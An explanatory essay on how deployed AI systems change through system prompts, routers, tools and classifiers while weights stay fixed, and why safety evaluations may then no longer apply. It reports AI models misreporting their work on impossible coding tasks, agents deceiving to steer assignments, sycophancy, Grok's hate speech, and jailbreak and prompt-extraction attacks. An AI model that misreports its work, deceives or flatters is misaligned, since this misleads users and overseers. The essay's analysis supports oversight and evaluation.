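# Changing a deployed AI system without changing its weights: prompts, routing, tools and the case for reassessment

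## What a deployed AI system contains besides its weights

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of one or more language models and much other software. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are billions of numbers set when the developer trains it on data. The weights then stay the same until the developer trains the model again, however many people use it.

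A model is one set of weights and the program that runs them. Users interact with a system, which is one or more models plus the instructions, tools, filters and settings around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research, uses OpenAI's products as its example. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. A system's configuration is everything in it that someone can change without changing the weights of the models that answer.

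Developers test a model for dangerous behaviour before they release it. They keep changing the system after release, and many of these changes affect only its configuration. How far the test results still apply after such a change depends first on which parts of the system can be changed.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find a free hour on Thursday and to draft a reply to an email from the landlord.

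Before the model receives that sentence, the app places a system prompt in front of it, a text in ordinary language that tells the model how to behave. Every conversation in Claude's apps begins with one, according to Anthropic's documentation page *System prompts*. The prompt supplies recent facts, such as the names of Anthropic's current products, and encourages habits such as discussing topics objectively. Anthropic edits it from time to time. An edit needs no training, so it can reach users as quickly as any other software update, but it can also be made without the required approval. In 2025, xAI had to reverse an unauthorised edit to the prompt of its chatbot Grok (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026, *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*). For current models, Anthropic publishes only the version of the prompt used in some chats with web search turned off.

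A deployed model's instructions often come from other businesses as well as the company that made it. These businesses can send requests to the model through an API, a connection between their own software and the model maker's. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, distinguishes system messages, developer messages and user messages, and describes training the models to obey them in that order of priority. Developer messages come from the business that builds on the model, so a bank that uses GPT-5 for its help desk can change part of the configuration at any time.

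Next, a router may select which model answers. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, ChatGPT contained a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for hard ones. The router selected between them based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and hints such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over. Users now make more of this choice themselves, from a menu of models and thinking levels that OpenAI explains in its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. ChatGPT may still switch to another model after a user reaches a limit, and in an October 2026 version of that page, OpenAI told Plus and Pro subscribers that it could also switch automatically for safety.

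The operator can change the routing rules overnight. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was ending the automatic routing of harder questions to its reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, a low-priced plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* recounts that the magazine Wired spotted the announcement there. Users largely have to ask to find out whether they have been switched to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a September 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that safety routing works message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model when asked.

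The chosen model then writes out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much of this it does. Users pick a level from a menu, but the company decides how much reasoning each level provides. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light levels of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and accidentally shortened the Extended level too. It restored Extended on 4 February, 25 days later, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Until then, subscribers who chose Extended got less reasoning under the same label.

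To find the free hour, the model needs the calendar, and a language model by itself can only write text. So it writes a request in a fixed format. The harness, the software that runs the model in a loop, reads the request, looks up the calendar, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer. (Many authors call this software scaffolding. The example in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is an outside calculator that helps a system with arithmetic.)

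Tools change often, and several parties can change them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, on 27 October 2026 users on every plan gained the option to connect their iCloud mail and calendar, which lets ChatGPT search their inboxes and change their appointments. Users know about this change because they have to link the account themselves. Since 30 October 2026, according to OpenAI's API *Changelog*, businesses have been able to replace an agent's whole list of tools in the middle of a session, and some of the new tools become available the next time the harness calls the model. The business's customers may never learn which tools are on the list.

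A safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that looks for harmful content and blocks or diverts what it finds, may check the draft before it reaches the user. Some classifiers also check the request before it reaches the model. Operators can replace classifiers quickly. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a platform that keeps several versions of a filter in service at once, so that engineers can add a new version without disturbing the old ones and roll it back instantly. Some changes don't require a new classifier. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety design for small language models, lets the operator change the moderation rules and thresholds by editing settings. The user usually sees only a refusal and often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter.

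### What a fixed name guarantees

Developers offer fixed model names so that businesses building on a model can rely on it to behave consistently. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model name refers to one unchanging set of weights, and any update to them gets a new name. However, the "serving infrastructure" can change under an existing name. This includes the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which picks each next word from the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic describes the resulting differences in behaviour as minor and occasional, but tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a stable model starts to behave unexpectedly.

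In September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had weakened both models' understanding of pictures. It kept the models' names and advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations.

Some model names do not always refer to the same weights. An alias is a name that the developer points to whichever version it currently prefers. OpenAI moved its alias chat-latest to a new version in August, October and November 2026. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released ten documented versions under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. Even a name that always refers to the same weights can refer to different systems on different platforms. Microsoft's Azure cloud adds a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter.

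Abraham and Bucknall wanted to know whether an outsider could connect a published safety evaluation to the system that a company actually serves. They scored nine developers on public documents and ordinary API access:

| What the developer offers | Developers out of nine |
| --- | --- |
| Dated or versioned model names | 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 |
| A public list of which version each alias stands for | 2 |
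| An evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| A way to check that the system served is the one tested | 0 |

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also reports that none of 13 developers and hosting companies publicly documents the full link. Both studies measure disclosure, and a company with perfect internal records could still score zero, so neither study shows that developers fail to retest. They show that outsiders have to take the link on trust. The obstacle is not wholly technical, since Replicate, a hosting company, already labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which anyone can note and later use to confirm that the version is identical.

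### Capability, propensity and affordance

Changing a system's configuration can raise risk in different ways, for which the literature has separate terms. A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of a chatbot model that sits unused in storage but still has the capability to hold a conversation.

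A propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, usually refused to write hateful text, but users could get it to do so with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a refusal. Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual refusal as a propensity not to produce such content.

An affordance is something in the model's surroundings that lets it act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of email. A model may have the skills to correspond with strangers, but it cannot do so until someone connects it to a mail server.

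New tools add affordances, and new system prompts mostly shift propensities. One example from Sharkey and colleagues is harder to classify. They imagine a model with no skill at cyberattacks whose system prompt contains the manual for a piece of attack software. After reading the manual, the model can attack. They count this as a change in the system's capabilities, perhaps large enough to call for a new audit. On the definition above, the model had the capability all along, since it could attack when well prompted, and any test without the manual missed it. On either view, a test result depends on what the testers give the model.

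### What a safety assessment covers

A safety assessment consists of the tests and judgement a developer uses to decide whether a system's risks are acceptable. Before a major release, it usually centres on two kinds of test, and the developer publishes a summary called a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 is a typical example.

Capability tests look for dangerous abilities. OpenAI tested, for example, whether GPT-5's reasoning model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could, but treated it as if it could and turned on the matching safeguards. These tests depend heavily on elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do, because a weak attempt makes the model look safer than it is. Developers sometimes test versions well beyond the product they intend to sell. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic's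 card for Claude Opus 4.7 gives some dangerous-capability results as the highest score among several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. An upper limit found this way should still hold after many later configuration changes, provided that the testers equipped the model at least as well as any later user will.

Safeguard tests measure how well protections work. OpenAI ran known jailbreaks against GPT-5, hid hostile instructions in web pages and tool results, and checked whether a user could get the model to ignore its system message. Against jailbreaks that asked for help with non-violent crime, the reasoning model avoided unsafe output in 99.5% of cases and the fast model in 93.4%. The protection a ChatGPT user got from the model therefore depended on which one the router chose. The card also covers propensities. In coding tasks that a hidden obstacle made impossible,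 the reasoning model misreported what it had done in 17% of cases, compared with 47% for its predecessor, o3.

A developer uses such results as a warrant, a reason to believe that the risks of release are acceptable. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the logic of government testing. An institute receives a model, tests it and reports its findings, which hold for the public until the next update because the public gets the same model. The essay is about a future in which models learn continuously from their users, and it treats today's frozen weights as reassuring by comparison. But freezing the weights fixes only one part of the system. The warrant strictly covers only the tested range, meaning the configurations included in the assessment, and applying it to any other configuration requires an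 inference.

OpenAI made such an inference in the GPT-5 card about ChatGPT's "pro" version, which used the same reasoning model with a setting that applied more computing power in parallel to each question. OpenAI judged the existing safety results to be "strong proxies" for this version and did not run the tests again. Neumann and colleagues want developers to repeat tests after every update to a system prompt or to the environment in which it operates.

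Routers and classifiers can have their own weights, which developers also train. OpenAI trained GPT-5's router continuously, on signals such as how often users switched models manually. A system can therefore get new weights every week while the models that write the answers keep theirs. So "the same weights" has to mean the same weights in the models that answer. If those stay the same but another part of the system changes, does the warrant still hold?

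## System prompts: how a few lines of text change behaviour

Developers routinely use the system prompt to fix problems in a model's behaviour that they discover after release. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a newsletter column from May 2025, reports that Drew Breunig read a 17,000-word prompt for Claude and found many such "hotfixes". One line gave Donald Trump as the president, which Claude could not have learned in training because its data stopped in October 2024.

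### How a prompt acts on a model

The model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one continuous text, with markers that show where each part begins. Every word in both parts shifts the probabilities of the words the model may write next. Training inclines a model to give the system prompt priority over the user's message, but does not guarantee it. The effect of a line in a prompt therefore depends on what the model learned in training, the lines around it and what the user writes, whereas a machine executes a line in a computer program the same way each time.

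In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how far prompts alter the computation inside a model. They put 100 questions to 17 models, with and without each of 20 system prompts. A language model computes in layers, and they counted a layer as changed if its numbers with and without the prompt scored below 0.95 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50% of the layers on average. Formatting instructions changed 45%. Safety instructions changed only 7%, about as few as near-empty prompts did (5%), although the safety prompts were slightly longer than the persona prompts. A prompt that lifted all restrictions changed the layers in almost the same pattern as prompts that imposed restrictions.

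Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply. Their design supports a weaker claim, because the 100 questions covered facts, reasoning and creative writing, which gave an instruction to refuse harmful requests little to act on. The similarity score also measures how much a layer changed but not in which direction, so two prompts with opposite effects can score alike. The experiment does show that instructions of about the same length can differ sevenfold in how much of the model they disturb. This matters for behaviour, since the models whose layers changed more also tended to change their answers more (a rank correlation of 0.76).

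Outside researchers disagree about what prompts achieve. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers from 2022 to 2025 and found contradictory claims about every purpose of prompting it examined. Some papers recommend long, specific prompts, while others found that short ones worked better. Many treat personas as a dependable way to adapt a model, but one concluded that their effect "might largely be random". Another found that models sometimes followed lower-priority instructions more reliably than higher-priority ones.

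### Grok's prompts in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offers Grok as an ordinary chatbot and also as an account on the social network X, which replies in public to users who tag it. Between February and July 2025, xAI repeatedly had to correct Grok's prompts after public complaints.

In late February, users asked Grok 3 who spread the most misinformation on X and found, in its displayed reasoning, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction only partly worked. In an archived conversation described by Euronews (2025), Grok said it lacked the data for a definite answer but still named Musk as "a notable contender". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the edit. He blamed an employee who had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", according to Fortune (2025), which describes the censorship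 as brief. xAI removed the line once users pointed it out. When Euronews then repeated the question, Grok answered "Elon Musk".

The next edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For several hours, Grok's account on X brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions users who had asked about a wrestling match, a baseball player's salary and the renaming of HBO's streaming service. Late the next day, xAI announced that an unauthorised edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes a statement in which the company admitted that someone had got round its review process for prompt changes. xAI did not name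 the person.

xAI restored the earlier prompt and made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It would add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review. And a team would watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

The best-known version of the rogue instruction comes from Grok itself, which gave it to the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci. Platformer warns against trusting it, because chatbots invent such things. If the text is genuine, the edit asked Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that Grok had applied the instruction to a subject its author never had in mind.

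Two changes came close together in July, the first of them deliberate and public. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added lines to the published prompt that told Grok to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. (Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit, dates the edit to Monday 7 July.) Users soon noticed a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

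At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares the input for Grok's account on X. The update brought back instructions that the company had retired. Over the next day, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind "anti-white" activism. The instructions stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the account's replies.

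xAI's explanation followed on the night of Friday 11 July. Its engineers had run ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt and checking whether the behaviour stops. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the lines they identified. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another asked it to understand the tone and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last asked it to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". Together, according to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo whatever came earlier in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new prompt. It also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage that Wccftech quotes.

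By then xAI had released Grok 4, which had a different problem. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts about it and relied on them. Nothing in its prompt called for this, and the prompt asked for sources representing all sides of a controversy. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that small changes in the question had a large effect. When asked "Who should one" instead of "Who do you", Grok 4 gave a longer answer with a range of sources. xAI said that the model, having no opinion of its own, looked for what its maker or Musk thought. Grok 4 had also searched the web for its own surname, found the July jokes and answered "MechaHitler".

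xAI changed the prompt on 13 July and again on 15 July. Willison, a programmer who had reproduced the searches for Musk's views, found the new lines on GitHub. One began "Responses must stem from your independent analysis" and ruled out the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok. Another told Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and xAI later extended it with the words "even when asked". In a comment inside the prompt, xAI added that it was also working on a fix to the model. So the company itself treated the prompt as a patch over a propensity that came from the weights.

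### What outsiders could check

The parts of xAI's account of July that outsiders can test mostly hold up. Sixteen hours from 11 p.m. Pacific time ends at 3 p.m. the next day, or 6 p.m. Eastern. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok's account disowned its earlier posts around 6 p.m. Eastern on 8 July. A sudden overnight change also fits a new instruction better than a slow drift in training data.

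The main claim is harder to confirm. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the published history of Grok's prompts for the line about offending people who are politically correct and did not find it. This does not refute xAI, which had said that the text came from old code and which copied prompts to GitHub by hand. But the public record that xAI had set up in May to restore trust did not contain a line that the company blamed for the worst incident.

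The phrase "independent of the underlying language model" is also ambiguous. It could mean that xAI did not change the weights that night, which is plausible, or that the weights had nothing to do with what happened, which is doubtful. An instruction to match the tone of a thread yields praise of Hitler only if the model is prone to writing it. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a tendency of the model. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, thought it likely that a badly phrased prompt and new training data had both contributed. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation that found xAI had told the people rating Grok's answers to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Musk had also announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", but there is no public record of what was changed.

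The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed. This was an earlier sign that the prompt was not the only control on Grok's answers.

An outsider with API access could have tested the broad reading by giving the three blamed lines and a hostile thread to Grok 3, and then to other companies' models. If only Grok 3 had produced hate speech, that would have shown that its weights mattered. Only xAI's logs, however, can establish which text its servers were sending on the night of 7 July, and asking the chatbot is a poor substitute. When a user tried to get the prompt out of Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version that reasons for longer, it refused, or seemed to. Willison first reported this as secrecy, then as a possible display bug, and then added that any text it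 did reveal might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which it could have retrieved through a web search.

### Three ways for a prompt to go wrong

The February and May edits were unauthorised. Preventing such edits requires access control enforced by software, because in May somebody bypassed the existing review process.

xAI made the July weekend edit openly, and review would not necessarily have stopped it. A line permitting politically incorrect claims if they are "well substantiated" looks defensible to a reviewer reading the prompt, because its effect appears only in the answers. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", so xAI may have wanted part of the shift that users noticed. NPR reported that xAI removed the line on 8 July, the day of the antisemitic posts, which suggests that the company also suspected the line at first. A similar permission remained in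 Grok 4's prompt.

The deprecated instructions returned when xAI changed the code that assembles the prompt. Nobody had edited the prompt's text, so a rule requiring review or a new safety test for every prompt edit would not have applied. To catch this failure, a company has to record the complete text that reaches the model and compare it with the approved version. Monitoring is the fallback, but it was slow in this case. xAI wrote that it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but the account kept posting until about three in the afternoon.

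### What controlled experiments show

Experiments that keep the questions the same and vary only the prompt show how large and regular a prompt's effects are, whereas an incident shows only what a prompt can do to one model in one setting.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) asked whether safety prompts make models better at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to refuse. They wrote eight kinds of prompt, including some that prioritised refusal and some that prioritised direct answers. Each kind had three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. They tested the prompts on 13 models, using requests from publicly available safety tests, some harmful and some that only sound harmful.

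To separate the two effects, they borrowed signal detection theory from psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The model's ability to tell the two kinds of request apart is d′ = z(H) − z(F), and its reluctance to refuse is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. If a prompt makes a model refuse more of everything, c falls and d′ stays the same.

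That is roughly what happened. Average c was 0.55 under the prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under those that favoured refusing, and all 13 models moved in that direction. The effect on d′ was small and varied from model to model. With d′ fixed at 2.4, close to the average, the drop in c raises refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from 4% to 7%. Prompts with concrete criteria and a default for doubtful cases also produced more refusals than vague ones, with no reliable gain in d′. How well a model told safe requests from unsafe ones depended overwhelmingly on which model it was.

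These results imply that a prompt edit makes previously measured refusal rates out of date but probably leaves the model's underlying ability to discriminate unchanged. The evidence is thinner for the newest models because cost limited Gupta and Tanwisuth to 28 to 30 requests each for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also used a small language model to classify the answers, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with its labels 69% of the time.

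*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found a similar trade-off with a different kind of attack, in which the harm comes from combining several pieces of information. A system prompt that asked models to consider the potential harm of the combined information improved safety in all three models tested. It also made GPT-5.2 and GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models, refuse more harmless but sensitive questions, which a developer who tested only the attacks would have missed. The refusal rate on these questions rose from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2 and from 4.7% to 11.7% for GPT-oss-20b.

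Tests for misconduct can mislead in the same way. In *Trilemma* (2026), AI agents had reasons to steer a work assignment in their favour and hide their motive. In one version, another agent was told to press them for their real reasons. When the researchers made that agent's instructions neutral, the share of agents making false claims fell from 30% to 13%, but the share that misled by other means rose from 41% to 52%. About a quarter of the agents avoided deception in each version. A test that counted only false statements would have suggested that deception had more than halved. The researchers changed the other agent's user prompt, not a system prompt, but the lesson also applies to testing system prompts.

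Prompts can also affect how a model treats people. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) compared telling a model who the user is in the system prompt with telling it in the user's own message. The researchers gave six commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google one of 50 demographic descriptions of the user, such as "Christian" or "socialist". Each model then described all 50 groups, and a program scored how negative the descriptions were. For each group, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions given to different users. In five of the six models, the gap was wider when the information was in the system prompt, most of all in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When told in the system prompt that the user was a socialist, that model accused centrists of upholding economic inequality, but it described them in neutral terms when the user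 claimed to be a socialist.

In another test, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants. Information in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the baseline than the same information in the user's message, again in five of the six models.

The study attributes these differences to position, but its two conditions also differed in wording. Only the system prompt included a request to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", and that request may account for some or all of the effect. Either way, the study shows that a single line about the audience, which a business might add to be helpful, can change how a model describes other people and whom it puts first.

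The average effects in these experiments are modest compared with what happened to Grok. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, prompts about refusal raised the refusal rate from 15.5% to 20.8%. One reason for the contrast is that nobody reports on prompt edits that do little. Another is that test questions are fixed and arrive one at a time, whereas Grok read live threads in which people were trying to provoke it. xAI traced the July posts to the combination of Grok's instructions and those threads. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their results extend to deployed systems, where a prompt mixes many aims and the model also reads search results and past conversation. A test of a prompt edit should therefore use the whole prompt as the model receives it, and inputs like those real users will send.

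### The prompt as a quick repair

Prompt edits can be made quickly, which is risky but useful in an emergency. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that this was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the prompt change quickly reduced much of the harm, but gives no measurements.

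OpenAI published neither prompt, but a hacker called Pliny the Liberator tricked ChatGPT into revealing the text before and after the change. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows the two side by side. The old prompt included "Try to match the user's vibe". The new one included instructions to be honest and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

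The sentence had not caused the flattery, though at first it seemed to have done so. Aidan McLaughlin, who worked on the model, wrote at the time that the original system message had had unintended effects, but OpenAI later corrected that account. Other observers believed that the sentence had been in the prompt for much longer. The problem was in the weights. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers, and had not tested for sycophancy before release. The new prompt worked against the trained behaviour while the company restored the old weights. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar point in The Decoder (2025), saying that once training has made a model sycophantic, a change of prompt cannot simply switch that off.

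The line about the user's vibe closely resembles the one about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's posts in July. The vibe line turned out not to have caused the problem in ChatGPT's private conversations, but xAI says the tone line helped to produce praise of Hitler in public threads full of extremist posts. No one could have told from the wording alone which line was dangerous.

Requiring a full assessment before each prompt change would delay emergency repairs. If OpenAI had waited for one, users would have spent longer with the flattering model. But as the experiments on refusal show, an instruction that fixes one problem can create another. A company could deploy the repair immediately, test it while it is live, and keep the old prompt ready to restore if needed.

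### Which developers publish their prompts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, found that as of November 2025 only two of the eight developers it compared published system prompts for their leading products.

| Developer | What it published | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Prompts for Claude's website and mobile apps since August 2024, with a log of changes | Descriptions of the tools available to the model |
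| xAI | Prompts for Grok on its website and on X, and the text it adds to API requests | At least one line blamed for the July posts |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing for their leading systems | The whole prompt |

A developer's published system prompt, even if complete, would not include the instructions that other businesses add when they build on the model, and those businesses don't have to make them public. Companies could easily close some of the other gaps. Willison proposed that xAI's public record update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, so that nobody has to remember to copy it. This would have helped in July only if the record had included text inserted by other code.

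Companies argue that publishing a system prompt helps competitors and attackers, and some of the research that Neumann, Sargeant and Singh reviewed supports the concern about attackers. Other studies in their review found that outsiders can extract hidden prompts with high success, as happened with GPT-4o. Where extraction works, secrecy mainly stops well-intentioned people from reading the prompt.

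Governments have begun to ask for prompts too. Under a US executive order of July 2025, companies that sell language models to federal agencies may disclose the system prompt as evidence of ideological neutrality, and under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers give it to evaluators. *Prompt Governance?* warns of a "false sense of control", in which officials read a well-written instruction and assume that the model follows it. Neumann and colleagues recommend that companies document each version of a prompt, the reason for every change and who approved it, along with test results showing how reliably the prompt produces the intended behaviour. Anthropic's log and xAI's GitHub page were not set up to provide those results.

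## Routers: changing which model answers

Changing a router can give the user a different model, with different weights, whereas editing a system prompt changes the instructions a model receives. This matters because Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones depended far more on the model than on the prompt. The best documented router is the one OpenAI built into ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025 and changed repeatedly over the following year.

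### How GPT-5's router worked

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this menu a "very confusing mess", according to *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI made the new default "a single auto-switching system", though paying users could still choose the reasoning model themselves.

The fast model, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, succeeded o3. The router chose between them based on the request, while the switch to their smaller "mini" versions depended on how much the user had already sent.

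OpenAI kept training the router after launch, using how often users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and whether the answers were correct. If many users switched from the fast model to the slow one after asking a certain kind of question, a router trained this way would learn to send such questions to the slow model from the start.

None of those signals measures safety directly, and training on user preferences can reduce it. A few months earlier, user ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Similarly, if users preferred quick, agreeable answers to delicate questions, a router could learn to send those questions to the fast model. OpenAI gave the three signals as examples, so it may also have used safety signals.

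Routing saves money by sending easy questions to a cheap model. Robert Nishihara, a co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, told Goldman that it also lets a developer upgrade one part of the system without retraining the rest. Routing makes faults easier to locate, too. Latent Space's *GPT-5's Router*, an article in a newsletter for AI engineers, lists three places to look when an answer is bad: the routing choice, the fast model and the reasoning model. But tests of the two models don't cover the routing choice.

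### What OpenAI tested at launch

The GPT-5 system card reports safety results model by model. The gap between the two main models in resisting jailbreaks about non-violent crime, described earlier, appeared in other categories too:

| Failure in the test | Fast model | Reasoning model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe answer to a jailbreak about violence | 5.2% | 0.1% |
| Unsafe answer to a jailbreak about abuse, disinformation or hate | 2.2% | 0.1% |
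| Unsafe answer to a jailbreak about sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| False answer to a short factual question, without web access | 47% | 40% |

These rates come from deliberately difficult tests, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users saw such failures. But they show that the router's choice could matter a great deal. The choice also mattered on the hard version of HealthBench, a test of answers about health, where the reasoning model scored 46.2% and the fast model 25.5%.

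A developer cannot assume that switching to a mini version lowers every risk. The small reasoning model gave false answers to only 26% of the factual questions, mainly because it declined to answer more often. It was also slightly safer than the full-size model on biology prompts written by expert testers, giving acceptable responses to 93.6% of them compared with 92.1%. But it was more capable in simulated attacks on computer networks. Without hints, it completed one of the five scenarios twice in 30 attempts, while the full-size model completed none. OpenAI judged that neither model came close to posing a serious cyber risk.

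OpenAI tested ChatGPT as a whole. Outside testers attacked its safeguards in the finished product, and two groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack it through its connections to other applications. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. But the card does not show how often the router sent risky requests to the less resistant model, so readers cannot combine the separate results into a failure rate for ChatGPT.

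The router also affected which protections applied. OpenAI said its automated monitor for dangerous biology covered all traffic to the two reasoning models, and did not list the fast model. That may have been reasonable, since OpenAI was concerned about the reasoning model's abilities. But if a developer later puts a more capable model on the fast route, it has to extend the monitor to cover that model.

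### From the models' failure rates to the system's

Let w be the share of requests that the router sends to a model, and r the share of those requests on which the model fails. The system's failure rate R is the sum of w × r over all the models:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Suppose a fast model fails on 2% of sensitive requests and a reasoning model on 0.5%. The router sends 80% of sensitive requests to the reasoning model, so the system fails on 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.8% of them. The company then adjusts the router to save money, and the reasoning model's share falls to 30%. The failure rate nearly doubles, to 0.3 × 0.5% + 0.7 × 2% = 1.55%. Neither model has changed, so repeating the tests on each would give the same results as before.

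The r in the formula is a model's failure rate on the requests it actually receives, which may differ from its rate on a standard test. Suppose the fast model's 2% is an average of 1% on plainly worded sensitive requests, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 6% on ambiguous ones. The reasoning model fails on 0.5% of each kind. If the router sends 20% of requests to the fast model, the system fails on 0.6% of requests when those are all plainly worded and 1.6% when they are all ambiguous. Each model's share of requests is the same in both cases, so a developer who monitored only the shares would miss the difference.

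A router's average accuracy can rise even as it gets much worse at handling sensitive requests. Suppose again that sensitive requests are 1% of all traffic. A routing decision is correct if it sends a sensitive request to the reasoning model, or an ordinary request to whichever model suits it best. An update raises accuracy on ordinary requests from 95% to 96% and lowers it on sensitive requests from 80% to 30%. Overall accuracy rises from 94.85% to 95.34%, even though the router now misroutes 70% of sensitive requests instead of 20%.

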